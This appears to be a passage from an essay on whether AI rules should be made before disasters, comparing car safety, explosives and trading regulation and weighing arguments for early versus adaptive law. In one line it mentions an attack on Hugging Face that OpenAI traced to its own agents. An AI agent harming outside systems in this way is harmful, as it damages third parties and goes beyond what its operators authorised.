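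Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, but it took some time to spread, so eight years is the longest reasonable estimate of the delay. The three-year delay for trading starts in 2007, when new SEC rules linking the electronic exchanges took full effect and fast trading grew quickly. According to the SEC, some estimates put high-frequency traders at half or more of all trading volume by June 2010. Starting instead in 1998, when the SEC first let electronic trading systems register as exchanges, would make the delay 12 years.

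Annual US road deaths rose from 4,079 in 1913 to 50,894 in 1966, while deaths per mile driven fell by 86 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the rate could have concluded that the problem was going away without intervention.

Engineers already knew how to make cars safer. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes how Ford advertised a range of safety features in 1956, sold few of the cars and gave up. The politics changed in the 1960s. A Senate committee began hearings in March 1965, and that November the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed carmakers rather than drivers. General Motors' lawyer hired private detectives to look for damaging facts about Nader, and the company's president had to apologise at a televised hearing. The House of Representatives then passed the vehicle safety bill by 317 votes to none. Half a century of deaths had preceded the first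 hearing. Congress then took about 18 months to pass the final law, and the General Motors scandal, rather than a crash, sped it up.

Britain's explosives law was less clearly a response to an accident. The barge that blew up beside Regent's Park in October 1874 killed three men and "accelerated" the 1875 Act, according to Camden Council's *Macclesfield Bridge Explosion*. But Hansard shows that the Commons had appointed a committee on explosives in April, six months before the explosion. The barge was also carrying gunpowder, not dynamite. An official report quoted by The Victorian Web lists about five tons of gunpowder and a few barrels of petroleum, along with sugar, nuts and coffee.

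The SEC also started before the Flash Crash. It proposed the Market Access Rule on 13 January 2010, almost four months before the crash, as Langton (2010) reported in *SEC initiates review of market structure issues*. At the same time, in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the SEC asked the public whether its rules needed to change because trading technology had changed.

The SEC proposed the audit trail 20 days after the crash, but putting it in place took far longer. According to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), the agency made the proposal in May 2010, adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges chose a contractor to build the trail in 2017 and replaced that contractor in 2019. In 2022 the SEC gave exchanges two more years to meet some of the requirements, according to MLex's *US securities exchanges granted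 two-year delay to comply with CAT requirements* (2022).

### Why people could learn from those accidents

Accidents led to better rules because they were frequent, limited in size, traceable to a cause and survivable for society as a whole.

About 139 people a day died on the roads in 1966. Chance would usually change an annual total that large by only a few hundred from one year to the next. A rule that saved 1,000 lives a year could therefore show up in the figures, if researchers allowed for changes in traffic and drinking.

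The accidents also did limited damage. A car crash kills the people in a few vehicles, and the barge destroyed one bridge. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the Flash Crash that evening. Since each accident left most of society unharmed, lawmakers could correct a bad rule before the next accident. China, for example, dropped its circuit breaker after four days.

Tracing causes took more work. Investigators could list the barge's cargo and find the server that ruined Knight, but when President Lyndon Johnson signed the 1966 Act, he said nobody knew for certain whether faulty brakes, soft road edges, drunk drivers or deer caused more crashes, according to the LBJ Library's *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety* (1966). By his count, more than 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads that century. He blamed the uncertainty on "too meager" local and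 state information.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

| Condition | Everyday harm, such as fraud or biased hiring | Rare catastrophe, such as an AI-designed epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Yes | No |
| Limited in size | Usually, though one flaw can affect every user of a model | No |
| Traceable to a cause | Often difficult | Uncertain |
| Survivable for society | Yes | Perhaps not |

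Waiting for evidence is reasonable for much everyday harm. If an AI tool gives bad tax advice, its users lose money, some of them complain, and regulators can act before many more people lose out. But the cause of a harm can be hard to trace. A job applicant may never find out that software rejected them, so even for everyday harms, regulators need records and reports to learn much.

Rare disasters are different because a quiet period says so little. If accidents happen independently, once every T years on average, the chance of having none for t years is:

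P = e^(−t/T)

If a disaster happens once a decade on average, there is a 37 per cent chance of getting through the next ten years without one, even if nobody does anything. A rule that halved the risk would raise that chance to 61 per cent. A decade without a disaster is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with that rule as with a useless one. Ruling out the original risk with 95 per cent confidence would take 30 years without a disaster, and AI won't stay the same for that long.

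Irreversible harm is a separate problem from large harm. A bank collapse can be enormous, but a government can repay the depositors. Publishing a dangerous model's weights may hurt nobody that day, but the developer can't get the copies back, even if people learn from the accident how to prevent the next release.

Regulators can learn something from near misses, which do tolerable harm. The attack on Hugging Face was limited and survivable, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents within nine days. But a small accident is a good guide to a large one only if both happen in the same way. Explosions of different sizes do, but a more capable agent might fail in ways its predecessors could not.

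### The pace of AI and the pace of law

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the length of task AI models complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. If a trend continues, the length grows over t days by a factor of:

2^(t/D)

D is the doubling time. The table applies both estimates to the gap between a law's enactment and the date its duties take effect. For the EU, the gap runs from August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force.

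| Law | Gap | Growth if D is 196 days | Growth if D is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | 3 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | 12 months | 4 times | 19 times |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (December 2027) | 40 months | 74 times | 13,000 times |

The 13,000 mainly shows how quickly a small disagreement about the doubling time becomes a huge one about the future, and it should not be read as a forecast. METR's longest measurements are also unreliable, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A model's danger also does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, looks steadier. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Even so, on METR's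 slower estimate, models would change a great deal between the EU's decision to regulate high-risk systems and the day the duties apply.

Lawmakers have nevertheless moved faster on AI than they did on cars. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If wide use of AI began with ChatGPT, California's law took effect after just over three years, about as long as the Market Access Rule took. None of these laws followed an AI accident with mass casualties, so governments can regulate without waiting for a disaster.

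But a law passed early can still take effect late or require little. The EU's rules for the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but most of its duties for high-risk systems will apply only more than three years after the Act entered into force. The reporting duties in California and New York should help people learn from accidents, but they set no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

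### The dispute over acting early

Scherer (2016) makes the basic case for advance rules in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. People may be unable to foresee what an autonomous system will do or to control it afterwards, so rules that apply only after harm may fail, particularly if the risk is catastrophic. He proposes an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Liability would be limited for certified systems and strict for uncertified ones.

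Scherer concedes that rules set in advance are also hard to enforce. People can develop AI with little visible equipment, in scattered groups, and from components that others designed separately. Outsiders may also be unable to spot a dangerous feature. He still thinks regulation is possible, partly because large companies do much of the development. This remains largely true of the most advanced models, but less so of the open models that follow them.

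In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany instead proposes passing laws now that would tighten automatically when something measurable happens, such as a model reaching a set benchmark. Few duties would apply at first, because Skladany accepts that acting too early can discourage discovery. Companies would know in advance which duties would come later.

Choosing the trigger is difficult. China's circuit breaker had a precise trigger and still made matters worse. An AI benchmark may saturate or turn out to contain errors before the law it triggers is needed. A legislature could amend the trigger, but then the law would no longer adapt automatically.

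Opponents of early rules doubt that anyone can write them well. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that new technologies repeatedly provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation. Lawmakers have to guess how the technology will develop, well-organised companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and agencies struggle to update them. Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as contract law, criminal law and liability for injuries, and let judges adapt it case by case.

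In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, similarly criticizes "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rules, in which governments adopt a solution before they understand the problem. Broughel also thinks companies often have strong financial reasons to fix their own faults.

The history of explosives gives them some support. After several nitroglycerine explosions in 1868, Parliament passed an Act in 1869 that banned imports of nitroglycerine and restricted its transport. In an 1873 debate recorded in Hansard, the MP Staveley Hill said that the bill was meant to last one year, but that a committee had removed the time limit, apparently by accident. He complained that the Act had given a monopoly to a rival explosive, gun-cotton, and accused a government chemist who held a gun-cotton patent of influencing the Act. The home secretary denied that the chemist had advised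 him. The charge of corruption looks weak, but the Act affected competition whether or not the charge was true. Gun-cotton was also not obviously safer, since it had exploded at Stowmarket in 1871.

The audit trail's running costs support the point about forecasts. In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but by 2025 the annual cost was more than $248 million, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule and take over the system from the exchanges, while keeping most of the reporting. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that having 29 owners had made the system difficult to administer.

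Yet both of these rules came after accidents. Parliament wrote the 1869 Act in a hurry because people had just died, and the Flash Crash didn't help the SEC predict what its rule would cost. Haste and poor forecasts are not reasons to wait for a disaster, which is likely to make lawmakers hurry even more. Parliament's 1874 committee began work before the barge exploded and had time to produce something better. The 1875 Act replaced a patchwork of older laws and also covered explosives that nobody had yet invented.

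Courts have also been slow. New York's courts took 120 years to settle who pays for damage from careful blasting. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer had no duty to design a car that would protect people in a collision. Another appeals court disagreed in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), two years after Congress had acted. Judges can also do little until somebody has been hurt and can name a defendant, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody able to do that.

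Established companies don't always welcome regulation. The big American carmakers at first resisted the 1966 Act, according to the University of Delaware Library. But large AI developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, which is a good reason to exempt small firms from costly duties unless their models are unusually dangerous.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Dickinson accepts that new statutes are sometimes sensible. Broughel accepts regulation where existing law is inadequate and markets fail badly, and writes that existential risks will probably need "special and potentially more aggressive solutions". However, he wants governments to prioritise those risks once someone has shown that the danger is large enough. Evidence about a disaster that has never happened would have to come from tests, near misses and theory, and the two sides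 mainly disagree about how much of it should be enough.

An early rule is easier to accept if lawmakers can undo it, though regulation can also cause permanent harm, as when patients die waiting for a treatment it delayed. Expiry dates are one safeguard, but they rely on legislators to keep track of them. The 1869 Act outlived its intended one-year term because someone struck out a clause, and the American chemical-security programme ended in 2023 because one senator blocked a quick vote to renew it.
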